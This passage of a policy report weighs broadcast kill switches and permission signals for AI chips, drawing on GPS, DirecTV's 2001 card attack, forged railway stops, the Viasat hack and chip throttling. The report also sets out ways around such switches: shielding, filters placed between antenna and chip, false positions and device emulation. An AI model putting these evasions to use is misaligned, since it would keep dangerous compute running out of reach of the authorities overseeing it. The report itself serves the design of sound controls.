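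The government had expected accuracy to improve from within 100 metres to within 20, according to *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability*. One monitored receiver's errors fell sharply at about 04:05 Universal Time, and its horizontal error over the next few hours was 2.8 metres, according to *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability*. Nobody had to visit or update any receiver. While the policy lasted, owners had been unable to refuse the errors because they came with the signal.

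Users could work around the errors, though. A fixed receiver at a surveyed position can measure how far off the signal is and transmit a correction to other receivers nearby. The US Coast Guard was already running such a service for ships in the 1990s, while the military was still degrading the signal.

The US government could still interfere with the signal after it ended the policy. According to a US fact sheet reproduced by the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy, the military could now degrade GPS in one region without affecting the rest of the world. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the Selective Availability feature. An archived version of *Selective Availability* says this was because the feature had left civilian users around the world uncertain about how GPS would perform. Foreign owners of AI chips might have the same worry about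 a switch controlled by another country, and a promise not to use it might not reassure them.

Selective Availability could impair GPS receivers because they are useless without the signal. An AI chip can calculate without a broadcast, so it depends on one only if its manufacturer builds in that dependence, as in the permission design.

Some GPS receivers also stop working in certain conditions without receiving a shutdown signal. Many civilian models give no position above an altitude of about 18 kilometres or a speed of 1,000 knots (1,850 kilometres per hour), because of export rules meant to keep them out of missiles. The manufacturer programs the limit into the receiver, and the satellites broadcast the same data to a missile as to a phone. The equivalent in an AI chip would be a fixed cap on its performance. A cap needs no transmitter and cannot be jammed, but it gives the authorities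 no control they can activate in an emergency.

### Keys for military receivers

GPS also carries encrypted signals for the US military and its allies, which are harder to jam or imitate. A military receiver needs a current secret key to use them. Some keys last only a day, according to Inside GNSS's *The Empty Field that Wasn't* (2026), and a receiver without a valid one has to fall back on the public signal. For most of the system's history, someone had to plug a loading device into each receiver to load new keys. This was a lot of work with hundreds of thousands of receivers in vehicles, aircraft and weapons around the world, and any that missed a visit lost access to the encrypted signals until someone could reach them.

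The military responded by sending keys over the air. The satellites broadcast the next key, encrypted with the current one, and a tamper-resistant module inside the receiver decrypts it. A receiver can obtain the next key this way only if it is switched on and already has the current key.

GPS satellites seem to have been making such broadcasts in public for nearly two decades. Every 12.5 minutes they repeat a 176-bit field that the official specification reserves for special messages in readable text. Steven Murdoch, a professor of security engineering at University College London, and his student Ahmed Kamruddin examined 24.09 million recordings of the field made between 2007 and early 2026. They found 5,009 different messages, almost all of which looked like random data. *The Quiet Numbers Station* (Bentham's Gaze, 2026) gives these figures, which correct lower ones in the Inside GNSS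 article. Every civilian receiver that decodes the full navigation message receives the field and ignores it.

The evidence that the text contains keys is circumstantial, since outsiders cannot decrypt it. The data looks random, which suggests encryption, and the timing of changes to the messages points more specifically to key distribution. On 26 May 2011, all 31 active satellites switched within a few hours to the same placeholder, a repeated test pattern. They had been changing their messages about every two and a half days, but for the next 11 years they did so about once a day. According to a 2015 military briefing, over-the-air key distribution began operating continuously in March 2011. Murdoch told 404 Media that he thought the evidence for key distribution was "pretty strong now" (404 Media, *The U.S. Military Quietly Turned GPS Into a Global 'Numbers Station'*). The messages have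 changed less often since May 2022, and nobody outside the military seems to know why.

If Murdoch is right, this is the nearest working equivalent of a permission signal, because a one-way broadcast renews the access of a very large number of devices, and a device that misses the renewal loses a function. Such a scheme needs little capacity. The field is 176 bits long but can carry only about 120 bits of information, because the specification allows only 45 different characters in it. The 16-byte (128-bit) hash-chain value described earlier would therefore have to be slightly shorter. One value a week could then serve every AI chip in the world, although most chips would need a rooftop antenna to receive it.

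However, the soldiers who use these receivers want the new keys. The scheme also has a weakness that would matter more if owners were unwilling. If every receiver with today's key can read tomorrow's, so can a captured receiver that stays switched on. The military could fix this by encrypting keys separately for different groups of receivers, but it would have to send more messages. An authority that wanted to cut off one data centre would have to do much the same.

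### Messages to phones and aircraft

Europe's Galileo satellites will eventually send emergency warnings straight to phones, even where a disaster has knocked out the mobile network. A national civil protection agency would write the alert, and Galileo would broadcast it with the hazard's type, severity, expected start and duration, the area affected and what people should do (GPS World, *EU to launch Galileo-based emergency alert system*). *Galileo Emergency Warning Satellite Service (EWSS)*, from the EU's space agency, EUSPA, gives an average transmission time of under 60 seconds. EUSPA still described the service as under development in September 2026.

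The warning only displays text, but its method of selecting recipients could be useful for stopping chips. A satellite's signal covers a huge area, so each phone has to compare its own position with the area named in the alert. A stop signal could also name an area, and only the chips inside it would halt. Each chip would need to determine its position, but satellite positioning rarely works inside a data centre, and an operator could feed the chip a false position outside the area.

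Galileo has also sent commands that change what a device does, in tests with aircraft distress beacons. These beacons transmit a plane's position to rescuers, and normally the crew or an automatic system turns them on. Engineers worked with the airlines Iberia and Air France to turn one on by satellite. In the simulated emergency, air traffic control had lost track of a flight over the Atlantic and nobody could contact it. The beacon came on within two minutes, and the team also tested switching it off, according to the European GNSS Service Centre. One intended use is when a plane has a "non-cooperative crew" and other means have failed.

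EUSPA reports that a published standard now describes how airlines could use such commands when neither the crew nor the automatic system has activated the beacon. The planned commands listed in EUSPA (2024) also include a self-test. A similar command for AI chips could reveal broken receivers before an emergency, but only if somebody could see the result. Rescuers know at once whether a command has worked because the beacon transmits a signal. With AI chips, inspectors might have to watch the site's power use instead.

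The beacon is designed to respond to a satellite command even if the people on board object. It has two advantages over a chip switch. The airline, which owns the aircraft, supports the command even if the crew does not. The crew also has a few hours at most in flight, and only the tools on board, to tamper with the beacon, while a data-centre operator can study a chip's receiver for years.

### Electricity meters on long wave

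Britain's Radio Teleswitch Service switched electrical equipment in people's homes for about forty years. Electricity suppliers sent data in the BBC's 198 kHz long-wave signal by slightly shifting the timing of the wave, which listeners couldn't hear. A receiver in or beside the electricity meter picked up the data and switched the meter between peak and off-peak rates. It could also turn on storage heaters, which store heat using cheap electricity at night and release it the next day.

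Every receiver got every message but acted only on those carrying the codes for its supplier and group. Some suppliers used this to vary the heating time with the weather forecast. Others gave neighbouring households different off-peak hours, to avoid overloading the local network. The same method would let an authority address batches of AI chips. The service sent 25 bits per second, so the 200-byte message for Buterin's three signatories would take 64 seconds, compared with 27 minutes on a long-wave time signal.

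The service was hard to end because millions of devices depended on one ageing transmission. The equipment had become too old to maintain properly, as the UK Government's *Government steps in to protect consumers with old energy meters* explains. Suppliers were due to turn the signal off on 30 June 2025, but 314,935 meters still needed replacing a month before. The government feared that households would lose control of their heating, so it agreed on a gradual withdrawal instead.

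Because the receivers had group codes, suppliers could withdraw the signal from one regional group at a time and deal with any problems before moving to the next. About 20,000 meters had lost their signal this way by March 2026, according to Ofgem (2026), Britain's energy regulator. Many of the affected customers never contacted their supplier, which Ofgem took as a sign that large numbers of meters no longer relied on the signal. Nobody could identify these meters beforehand because the industry's records were incomplete and sometimes wrong.

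The BBC's long-wave service closed in the last weekend of June 2026 (RadioToday, *Long wave ends but mast campaign begins* (2026)), and the teleswitch signal stopped permanently on 30 June. About 100,000 teleswitch meters were still in place, 33,000 of them in Scotland (STV News, *More than 30,000 RTS electricity meters switched off in Scotland* (2026)). Two weeks later the energy consumers minister, Martin McCluskey, declared the switch-off a success. He said some people had not known they had such a meter when suppliers knocked on their doors (STV News, *RTS switch-off completed successfully, says minister*).

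An authority could test a permission design for AI chips by copying the gradual withdrawal. It could withhold the signal from one small batch at an agreed time, check that the chips stopped and restarted, and then try another. The test would also expose chips that no longer depended on the signal, which would be a reason for alarm. But the authority would have to plan for the loss of its own transmitter. Ofgem had warned that a meter without the signal might leave the heating permanently on or off, depending on its state. A chip's designers would have to decide in advance whether a chip that lost the signal would keep running or stop.

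Householders had little reason to interfere with the teleswitch, because it gave them cheaper electricity at night. The service shows that a broadcast can switch more than a million devices for decades, but not that it can do so against their owners' wishes.

### Rockets that carry their own destruct receiver

A rocket that veers off course can kill people on the ground, so many rockets carry explosives that a safety officer can set off by radio. The officer usually works for the launch site, not for the company that owns the rocket. The system typically has two separate receivers with antennas on the rocket's outer surface, and each receiver responds only to a particular coded sequence. The officer first sends a command that arms the system and then one that destroys the rocket, which reduces the chance of setting off the explosives by accident.

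For the most dangerous flights, US licensing rules require the onboard equipment and the ground equipment each to have a design reliability of 99.9%, with 95% confidence. If both just meet that standard, the whole system works 99.8% of the time. Proving 99.9% by testing alone would take about 3,000 successful tests in a row, so engineers also rely on analysis, component tests and backup parts. If two receivers each work 97% of the time, at least one will work 99.9% of the time, provided that nothing makes both fail at once.

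That standard would still leave some AI chips running. If 100,000 chips each had their own receiver and circuit with 99.9% reliability, about 100 of them would miss a stop signal even with no interference. Those chips would be enough to run a large model, though not to train a leading one. Adding a spare receiver would not overcome shielding, because both receivers would be behind the same metal.

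Rocket companies install a device that can destroy their own rocket because they cannot get permission to launch without it. Inspectors can check the device shortly before the flight, and after lift-off nobody can touch it. The authorities could impose a similar condition on the sale of AI chips, but the buyer would have the chips for years, so inspectors would have to keep returning to get the same assurance.

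Some missiles and target drones on test ranges carry a dead man's switch that ends the flight if the command signal disappears for a set time. Many newer rockets, including SpaceX's Falcon 9, don't need a command. An on-board computer tracks the rocket's position and speed and destroys it if it crosses a set limit. This works because "off course" is easy to define and measure for a rocket, whereas nobody has an equally clear definition of an AI system that has gone wrong.

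### DirecTV's attack on pirated cards

On 21 January 2001, the US satellite television company DirecTV sent a signal that disabled many of its viewers' smart cards. Of these cases, this is the closest to a kill switch for AI chips, because the viewers did not want their cards to stop working.

DirecTV customers put a smart card, a plastic card with a small processor and memory, in their receiver. DirecTV used the satellite signal to tell the receiver which channels that card was entitled to. Pirates had learned to reprogram the "H" cards, which DirecTV had supplied from late 1996 to early 1999, to open every channel. The satellite link was one-way. Receivers could report back by telephone, but pirates unplugged the phone line, according to Slashdot's *DirecTV's Secret War On Hackers*.

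DirecTV could change the software on the cards through the satellite signal, and that became its weapon. The Register's *DirecTV attacks hacked smart cards* (2001) gives the fullest account of the contest, based largely on sources among the pirates:

1. In the 1990s, DirecTV broadcast a program that looked for altered software on the cards and damaged it.
2. The pirates responded by making their altered cards read-only, so that the signal could no longer change them.
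3. DirecTV then sent a few bytes of new data to all H cards, and reprogrammed the receivers to reject any card without them. The pirates had to copy the data onto their cards by hand or make the cards writable again.
4. DirecTV repeated this until it had made 63 updates, finishing in November 2000. The pirates realised that the fragments fitted together into a program, and worked out that it would allow the company to disable their cards permanently.
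5. On 21 January, a week before the Super Bowl, DirecTV sent the command that used the program. It wrote an endless loop into a part of the card's memory that nobody can write to twice, so the card got stuck.

According to another account, the attack damaged rewritable memory that controlled how the card started up (Next TV, *DirecTV Drops Bomb Before the Big Game*). DirecTV would not explain its method, but its director of communications called the attack "by far our most successful effort".

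No reliable count of the disabled cards exists. The Register reported "thousands" a few days later, while Keough, in *DirecTV Gets Aggressive on Signal Theft*, put the number in the hundreds of thousands. Coding Horror's *Revisiting the Black Sunday Hack* repeats an estimate that the attack disabled 100,000 cards and removed 98% of the pirates' ability to steal the signal. It also quotes a *Wired* article's figure of "tens of thousands". One pirate website estimated that the attack had hit 75–80% of hacked cards.

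These estimates are hard to reconcile. An industry publisher interviewed by Keough thought that about 500,000 people in the United States and Canada were stealing satellite television. If so, 100,000 cards would be a fifth of the total, although some pirates used other kinds of card and others may have started later. DirecTV could not count them, since its spokesman Robert Mercer told Keough that the company could not identify the viewers who had hacked cards. An authority that sent a stop signal to chips with no way to reply would be just as uncertain how many had stopped.

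The attack was large and selective. Sound & Vision's *The DirecTV Empire Strikes back* reports that DirecTV claimed about 9.5 million subscribers at the time. The same satellites served both subscribers and pirates, and the program identified altered cards by examining their software. That method would not work for AI chips, because a chip doing something dangerous is physically the same as the chip next to it. The authority would have to select chips by identity number, batch or place.

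### How the pirates recovered

Repairs began within days. A pirate who had lost access told Next TV that a programmer was already testing a workaround. Web advertisements for a "Black Sunday fix" followed, according to Next TV's *Black Sunday Fix Is in for DBS Pirates*. Some sellers repaired or reprogrammed damaged cards. A more lasting method used a personal computer to imitate a card. The receiver exchanged data with the computer, so the satellite signal never reached the real card and DirecTV's commands could not damage it. The Register reported that viewers who already used a computer this way had escaped the January attack.

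The operator of one pirate website expected the method to work until DirecTV stopped sending the data that H cards used. To do that without cutting off paying customers, the company would first have to replace their H cards. Plastic cards are cheap to replace, but a flaw in an AI chip's switch could mean replacing hardware worth tens of thousands of dollars per unit.

Mercer called the signal "a short-term solution". DirecTV also took legal action, and Keough counted more than 100 lawsuits against individuals in one year. The company got most of the names from customer records seized at the businesses that sold the equipment. It typically demanded about $2,400 from each person, but the industry publisher doubted that it could afford to pursue 100,000 households.

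A chip designer could make imitation much harder. The smart card was a separate part with a simple function, so a home computer could replace it. Petrie's security blocks do part of the AI chip's calculations, and the flexHEG supervisor is inside the same sealed enclosure as the chip, so replacing either would mean rebuilding the hardware. But the home computer also blocked unwanted messages to the card, and an operator could do the same to a chip by putting a filter between it and the antenna.

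### Owners who can do without the signal

The pirates could have avoided the January attack by disconnecting their satellite dishes, but they would have lost their television. They also had to put each of the 63 updates on their cards, because the receivers rejected any card without them. DirecTV had in effect put its stop signal inside a permission signal that viewers needed every minute.

A chip switch could copy this only if each permission period were very short, and every lost message would then interrupt the chips' work. A halted training job is far harder to tolerate than a blank television screen during a thunderstorm.

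Data-centre operators could also spend far more on evasion than buyers of hacked cards did. Keough put the price of a hacked card at $150 to $300, with repairs costing up to the same again. An operator with 10,000 AI chips could spend $3 million at $300 per chip, about 1% of the chips' cost at $30,000 each. That would pay for a team of engineers and a lot of shielding.

Large data centres are much easier to find than television pirates, because they need planning permission and a lot of electricity. They are also few enough that an authority could inspect each one and take its owner to court. Controlling AI chips might therefore rely more on law and inspection, which were too expensive for DirecTV to use against most pirates. These methods would be less effective against a government that ran its own data centres in secret.

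A broadcast could reach enough chips at an affordable cost. GPS serves billions of receivers, the teleswitch controlled more than a million, and a basic satellite receiver costs a few dollars, a tiny fraction of an AI chip's price. But the owners of these receivers wanted the signal, accepted it as a condition of something else they wanted, or could not separate it from the television they were pirating. None of these broadcasts has had to stop equipment whose owner could manage without the signal and had the money and time to remove or shield the receiver.

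## Cases in which broadcast commands failed or were forged

People other than a chip's owner could also defeat a broadcast switch. An outsider could forge its commands, an intruder could take over its control centre, and its own staff could send the wrong message or none. All of these have happened in systems that control trains, sirens, modems and clocks by radio or satellite.

### False stop orders on the railways

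Polish trains carry a receiver that applies the emergency brakes when it picks up a "radio-stop" signal, which railway staff send when they see danger. At about 23:30 on 25 August 2023, someone sent the signal without authority near Szczecin and stopped more than 20 trains. Traffic resumed at about 02:00, according to CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland*. More false signals elsewhere that weekend stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains in at least four regions, according to Radio Gdańsk's *False emergency signals halt trains across Poland*.

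Security Affairs' *Poland’s authorities investigate a hacking attack on country’s railways* explains that the radio system had neither encryption nor authentication, so a train could not distinguish a saboteur's signal from a railway worker's. Poland's security agency opened an investigation (Reuters' *Poland investigates hacking attack on state railway network* (2023)), and a senior official linked the incident to Russian efforts to destabilise the country. But a commentator quoted in Industrial Cyber's *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions* said that the railway already recorded several hundred false radio stops a year and had long treated them as hooliganism.

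The same commentator pointed out that the signal can only brake trains. It cannot change track signals, reroute a train or derail one. It also works only within range, so the saboteurs had to transmit in each region they wanted to disrupt. Someone who forged a stop signal for AI chips and got it onto a satellite would not need to transmit separately in each region.

Railways may tolerate false stops because a delay is much less serious than a collision, and a simple signal is more likely to work in an emergency. False stops are harder to justify for AI chips, because emergency stops should be very rare and a false one could halt thousands of businesses.

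On 5 April 2026, a student got past the security checks on the radio system of Taiwan's high-speed railway and sent a false alarm. The control centre's computer automatically passed the alarm to trains near the sender. Drivers braked four trains, one of them without passengers, causing delays that totalled 48 minutes, according to 張 (2026), *男大生入侵高鐵無線電系統！發緊急訊號釀3列車急煞 檢起訴求刑2年*. Prosecutors charged the student in October, according to Focus Taiwan (2026), *Student indicted over false alarm that halted high-speed rail trains*.

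The Next Web reports that the railway had not changed the system's cryptographic keys in 19 years. The rail regulator told the company to monitor its radio traffic, renew its identification codes and manage its equipment better. The company says it has done so and now also looks for radios that register from an unexpected place (SETN's *男大生駭無線電害高鐵急停 鐵道局調查結果「抓出3缺失」高鐵：已改善*).

A chip switch could avoid part of this problem because only the authority needs to send commands. On a railway, many staff need radios that can raise an alarm, and an outsider can try to imitate any of those radios. But the authority would still have to replace its keys regularly, which the railway apparently neglected to do.

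### The Dallas sirens

At 11:42 p.m. on 7 April 2017, all 156 emergency sirens in Dallas, Texas, went off, and staff took 95 minutes to silence them, according to the City of Dallas' *Update on Dallas sirens* (2017). Someone had apparently set off the sirens by broadcasting a few tones. The city at first blamed hackers, but three days later the city manager said the problem was in the radio system, not a computer, the Associated Press (2017) reported.

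A Dallas spokeswoman said staff had not set the hacked emergency siren system to use an encrypted signal (Campus Safety, *Lack of Encryption Causes Dallas Emergency Siren Hack*, 2017). The city has since added encryption. Encryption does not stop an attacker from recording a valid command and sending it again, though, so the command also needs a date or a counter.

The city had no quick way to cancel a false command, and staff had to shut the sirens down manually. The authority in charge of a chip kill switch would need a tested "resume" message from the start.

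### Street lamps and power plants on long wave

In 2024, the researchers Fabian Bräunlein and Luca Melette showed that forged commands work on the radio receivers that switch street lamps and power plants in central Europe. They had become curious about a box on a broken street lamp in Berlin and wondered whether they could use a whole city's lamps as a giant screen. No attack on the system is known.

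The box was a long-wave receiver. The company EFR runs three transmitters, two of them in Germany, for about 300 clients, mostly energy companies. A client submits a command over the internet, EFR broadcasts it, and every receiver with the right company code and group address turns a relay on or off. The system is much like Britain's teleswitch service, but it controls street lamps and solar, wind and biogas plants as well as meters and heating. Grid operators use it to reduce generation when a region has too much power.

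38C3's *BlinkenCity* (2024), the abstract of a conference talk by Bräunlein and Melette, gives the number of receivers as more than 1.3 million, in several countries. The transcript, Positive Security's *BlinkenCity* (2025), gives it as more than 1.6 million. The two researchers bought some receivers and found that the devices accepted forged commands, because the messages carried no proof of who had sent them. In one demonstration, a forged command cut off a small solar installation that was supplying about 2.5 kilowatts to the grid.

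The researchers estimated that the system controls about 60 gigawatts (GW) in Germany, made up of some 20 GW of equipment that uses electricity and 40 GW of solar and wind generation. Neither EFR nor the German regulator had a total, so the researchers based their estimate on the national register of power plants, answers from energy companies and published statistics.

For comparison, they calculated that a sudden imbalance of 18 GW could lower the frequency of a fully loaded European grid from 50 to 49 hertz. At that point, automatic equipment starts cutting off customers to save the rest of the grid. The unexpected loss of about 3 GW in Poland in 2021 lowered the frequency by 0.16 hertz. In proportion, a drop of 1 hertz would take about 19 GW, close to the calculated 18 GW.

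An attacker could not switch all 60 GW at once, because solar panels produce nothing at night and a forged signal has to reach each receiver. Covering Germany would take several powerful transmitters with very tall antennas, or control of EFR's transmitters. Bräunlein and Melette thought a hostile state would more plausibly take over those. A professor of power systems told the magazine *Der Spiegel* that an attack on this scale could black out all of Europe. Another grid expert doubted that the necessary conditions could occur, according to Fast Feed's *Researchers say new attack could take down the European power grid*, a short summary of a news report.

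According to Bräunlein and Melette, EFR already knew about the weakness. University researchers had described it in 2013, and by 2015 EFR had developed an encrypted version that no customer would pay for. When Bräunlein and Melette mentioned that large power plants were using the receivers, EFR replied that this "should not be the case", and later told its customers to stop. Its lawyers then tried to prevent the talk. Hours before the talk, EFR publicly denied that the attack was possible, although an earlier letter from its lawyers had accepted that it could work with many suitable transmitters more than 200 metres high.

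A more secure system began to replace the receivers in January 2025, but the researchers expected the change to take about seven years, and the largest plants were not due to start until 2028. Such slow replacement is a strong reason to build authentication into AI chips before they are sold. Once a million insecure receivers are in use, each owner has to pay for a replacement that mostly protects other people.

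### Genuine commands from a captured control centre

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, an attacker disabled tens of thousands of satellite internet modems across Europe. The modems used KA-SAT, a satellite owned by the US company Viasat. Viasat's own network sent the commands that disabled them, so the attacker did not need to forge a radio signal.

Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reports that an attacker got in through a badly configured remote-access device and reached the part of the network that manages the modems. The attacker then sent genuine management commands to a large number of modems at once. The commands overwrote data the modems needed to connect, and most of the affected modems went offline within about 45 minutes. Several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere lost their service.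 According to Aerospace America, the commands travelled through the satellite's beams, and the attack also cut off remote control of a fifth of the wind turbines that the manufacturer Enercon operated in Germany.

Viasat stabilised the network within days, but repairing the modems took much longer. Some could receive a fix over the air. For others, a new modem was the quickest fix, and Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 by 30 March and was still sending more. The modems were not physically damaged, and a factory reset could fully restore them.

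Digital signatures on the commands would not have stopped this attack if the management system had signed whatever its users sent. For a chip switch, the secret key should therefore be kept on a device with no network connection, and more than one organisation should have to approve each command. An intruder would then have to break into several separate systems or deceive the people who run them. The three international bodies in Buterin's proposal would provide this protection only if each checked the reasons for a command itself. If they all signed whatever one office sent them, an intruder would only have to compromise that office.

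An offline key works well for signing a weekly permission, because staff can do it at a scheduled time. It is more awkward for an emergency stop, which staff at several organisations might have to approve in the middle of the night.

The attack affected only one section of KA-SAT's customers, and did not affect Viasat's government users, airlines or other networks. Separate keys for different groups of chips would limit the damage in a similar way, as long as the authority did not manage all the keys from one computer.

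A halt command should also change as little as possible inside the chip. The modems were hard to repair remotely because the attack had left them unable to connect. If a halted chip keeps its receiver powered and its stored keys intact, the authority can reverse a false stop by radio, without a site visit.

### When GPS sent the wrong time

The legitimate sender can also broadcast wrong data by accident. GPS satellites broadcast their own system time and a small correction that converts it to Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the world's standard time. On 25–26 January 2016, fifteen satellites, half of those available, sent a correction that was wrong by about 13 millionths of a second, which put many thousands of GPS-controlled clocks out by that amount (Yao, Lombardi and colleagues, 2017, *The effects of the January 2016 UTC offset anomaly on GPS-controlled clocks*).

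The US Air Force traced the error to ground software, in a statement quoted by Chronos Technology (2016). The error appeared when operators removed the oldest satellite from the system, and they fixed it several hours later, at 6:10 a.m. Colorado time. Positioning continued to work because receivers use GPS's own time to calculate position. The only reported consequences for the electricity grid were alarms about lost synchronisation, according to NASPI's *An update on recent GPS timing issues* (2016).

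No authentication method would have caught this error, because the data really did come from GPS, but a check inside the receivers could have. The bad data broke the signal's published rules, and *2016 UTC offset anomaly impact* concludes that those rules give receivers enough information to detect such data and protect themselves.

An error of 13 millionths of a second would not affect a chip with a weekly permission, but a similar mistake in the permission's date or number could cause a false shutdown. Suppose the current permission is number 212 and the authority accidentally signs number 2,130 instead of 213. Chips that accept it will then reject every number from 213 to 2,130, so they will halt when the mistaken permission runs out. The authority could rescue them by continuing from 2,131, but a chip that records each number in write-once memory might have no space left.

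The chip could protect itself by refusing any number more than, say, 60 above the last one it accepted. But a chip that had spent over 60 weeks in storage would then refuse genuine permissions too, and its owner would need another way to restart it. A chip can also check that a date is plausible. Neither check would protect it from a stop command that staff sent by mistake, because the chip couldn't distinguish it from an intended one.

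### When Galileo fell silent for six days

Europe's Galileo system was unusable for navigation and timing for about six days in July 2019, although its satellites were healthy. Equipment on the ground had stopped calculating the satellites' orbits and time correctly (Spatial Source's *GSA launches investigation into Galileo outage* (2019)). The European GNSS Service Centre warned users on 11 July that the service might be degraded, announced an outage on 13 July and reported recovery on 18 July.

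The fault disrupted equipment at both of Galileo's control centres, in Italy and Germany, according to the German Aerospace Center, DLR (2019). De Selding's *Galileo July outage caused by ‘mishandling & improper installation of equipment’* reports that an independent inquiry blamed faulty installation and the mishandling of temporary equipment during an upgrade. A second control centre therefore offers limited protection if a single mistake can disable both.

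During the July 2019 outage, receivers that relied on Galileo alone could not work out a position, but those that could also use GPS or another system kept working (AIN's *Europe's Galileo GNSS Malfunction Was 'Major Incident'* (2019)). Galileo was still in an early phase, in which users were supposed to combine it with other systems, so its published standards were loose. berthub.eu's *The July Galileo Outage* calculates that they allowed an outage of 6.9 days in any 30. The recovery notice came 6.7 days after the first warning, so Galileo may have met its own standard.

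Under a permission design, a similar failure could halt every chip. Suppose the authority issues weekly permissions, publishes each one a day early and has no other way to deliver them. A 6.7-day transmitter failure would halt the chips unless the transmitter worked for part of the day before their permission expired. If the failure were equally likely to start at any time in the week, the chance of a halt would be about 81%, and the halt could last up to 5.7 days. With daily permissions published a day ahead, the chips would certainly halt, for about five days.

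Publishing each permission a week ahead would have kept the chips running throughout. But by the earlier calculation of delays, the chips would also have run for at least a week after a decision to stop them. A second delivery route with separate equipment, such as the internet, avoids that delay.

### Machines that stop when they lose contact

Two recent incidents resemble a permission design more closely, because losing a signal made machines stop. At 22:30 on 23 June 2026, the German railways' radio communication system failed nationwide, and Deutsche Bahn, the national operator, halted its trains (ABC News' *Trains halted across Germany because of communication system problem* (2026)). Without the radio, it could not run them safely. Engineers fixed the fault in about 90 minutes, and most services were running again before 01:00 (SC Media's *Nationwide GSM-R outage halts German trains*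 (2026)). No evidence of an attack had emerged.

Such faults can cause more disruption than deliberate interference. In March 2022, a failure of electronic traffic control systems in Poland took 457 trains out of service and delayed another 1,328 (*Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland*). That is about 18 times as many trains as the false radio signals affected in August 2023.

In late November 2025, hundreds of Porsche owners in Russia could not run their cars. The cars' factory-fitted alarm modules had lost a satellite connection and shut down the engines, according to The Moscow Times' *Hundreds of Porsche Owners in Russia Unable to Start Cars* (2025). It was not clear at the time why the connection was lost. Some owners got their cars running by disabling or restarting the module, and a large dealership removed or reset it, according to ThaiCERT's *Porsche outage in Russia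 highlights security risks in connected vehicles* (2025).

The module therefore stopped cars whose owners had done nothing wrong, and a mechanic could remove it. An AI chip could have both faults if it had a separate receiver board and no stored permission to keep running without a signal. Petrie's blocks and the flexHEG enclosure would be much harder to remove, but owners would also have fewer ways to recover when the signal fails through no fault of theirs.

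### Causes and remedies

The table groups the incidents by cause.

| Cause | Cases | Time to recover | Remedy for a chip switch | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receivers did not check who sent the command | Polish trains, Dallas sirens, European long-wave system (tests only) | About 1.5 to 2.5 hours | A signature with a date or counter | A thief may steal the key |
| The sender's keys were old | Taiwanese trains | 48 minutes of delays in total | Keys that expire | A thief may steal a current key |
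| An intruder controlled the real sender | Viasat modems | Days for the network, more than a month for some modems | Several organisations must approve each command | The intruder may deceive them all |
| The real sender broadcast wrong data | GPS clocks | Several hours | Chips reject implausible dates and numbers | Some mistakes look plausible |
| The signal stopped arriving | Galileo, German trains, Russian Porsches | 1.5 hours to six days, unknown for the cars | A second delivery route, or longer permissions | Longer permissions delay a shutdown |

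Some of these remedies conflict. Requiring several organisations to sign protects against a captured control centre, but it also gives the signal more ways to fail. Suppose that permissions are weekly and that each of three signers independently has a 1% chance of being unable to sign in a given week. If all three have to sign, the chips will miss about 3% of permissions, or one or two a year. If any two are enough, the figure falls to 0.03%, or about one in 65 years, and an intruder would still have to capture two signers. But a single body could no longer stop the chips by refusing to sign, and giving each body that power was a main purpose of Buterin's scheme.

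These incidents cannot be used to estimate a broadcast switch's failure rate, because they include only cases that went wrong and attracted attention. Attacks that failed or went unnoticed are missing, and nobody has counted the commands that worked in the same systems. Even Poland's several hundred false radio stops a year are hard to interpret without the number of genuine ones.

Even a full record of one system would give only a rough failure rate. Galileo had one outage of this size in its first two and a half years of service, from December 2016 to July 2019. If such outages occur at random, one in that time is consistent with a true rate anywhere from two a year to one a century. An authority could measure accidental failures much better by repeatedly testing a known number of chips, but this would not measure the risk of attack, because attackers look for weaknesses the tests missed.

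## What a chip could do on receiving the signal, and how soon chips could have it

Forged orders, mistakes and transmitters that stop sending can all cause a false shutdown. The damage depends on whether the chip disables itself permanently, halts until it receives a valid message, or keeps running at a lower speed.

| Response | Work in progress | After a false shutdown | What a dangerous AI system can still do on the chip |
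|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent disabling | Lost back to the last saved copy | The owner has to replace the chip | Nothing |
| Halt | Usually lost back to the last saved copy | The chip restarts on a valid message, and staff reload the jobs | Nothing until the chip restarts |
| Slowing | Continues at lower speed | Full speed returns almost at once | The same work, over a longer time |

Permanently disabling chips is hard to justify as a response to a broadcast. At $30,000 per chip, one false signal to 100,000 chips would destroy $3 billion of hardware, and the owners would have to wait for replacements. Permanent disabling makes more sense as a response to physical tampering, because a forged or mistaken broadcast could not trigger it. Ansari notes that in the flexHEG design, the chip could blow microscopic fuses if someone broke into its sealed enclosure.

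A halt costs much less. Training software regularly saves a copy of the model to separate storage, so a job that saves hourly loses half an hour of work on average. On 100,000 chips that is 50,000 chip-hours, or about $100,000 if a chip-hour costs $2. A chip that stops its clock but keeps its memory powered could in principle resume where it left off. However, training software typically times out if a chip doesn't respond for some minutes, so only a very short halt would avoid reloading the saved copy.

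The halt should also avoid corrupting saved work. When the allowance in Petrie's security blocks runs out, the chip starts producing wrong results, and some could get into a saved copy before anyone noticed. A chip could avoid this by warning its software shortly before the allowance runs out.

Halting many chips at once could destabilise the electricity grid. A million H100s and their servers use roughly 1.3 gigawatts at full load, so a signal that stopped several million in one region would suddenly leave the grid with far too much supply. Each chip could wait a random time of up to a few minutes before halting, but a dangerous system would also keep running during the delay.

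### Four ways to slow a simulated chip

The mildest response is to slow the chip down, and *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* describes how to build this. For the paper, four engineers at Princeton University simulated an NVIDIA A100, an AI chip from 2020, clock cycle by clock cycle. They tested the effect of restricting different parts of its memory system while it ran a language model.

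Running a language model has two phases. In the first, prefill, the chip processes the user's whole prompt at once, which takes a great deal of arithmetic. In the second, decode, it writes the answer one small piece at a time and spends much of its time waiting for data. The engineers recommend four controls. Three act on the L2 cache, which stores data on the chip so that its cores fetch less from the slower main memory. The fourth acts on the small, fast "shared memory" inside each core.

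The table shows how much performance the chip loses when it has an eighth of the normal amount of a resource or, for the cache delay, eight times the normal delay. A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit.

| Control | Loss in prefill | Loss in decode | Added flip-flops | Time to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 | 57 microseconds |
| Longer L2 cache delay | 3% | 80% | 10,680 | Not given |
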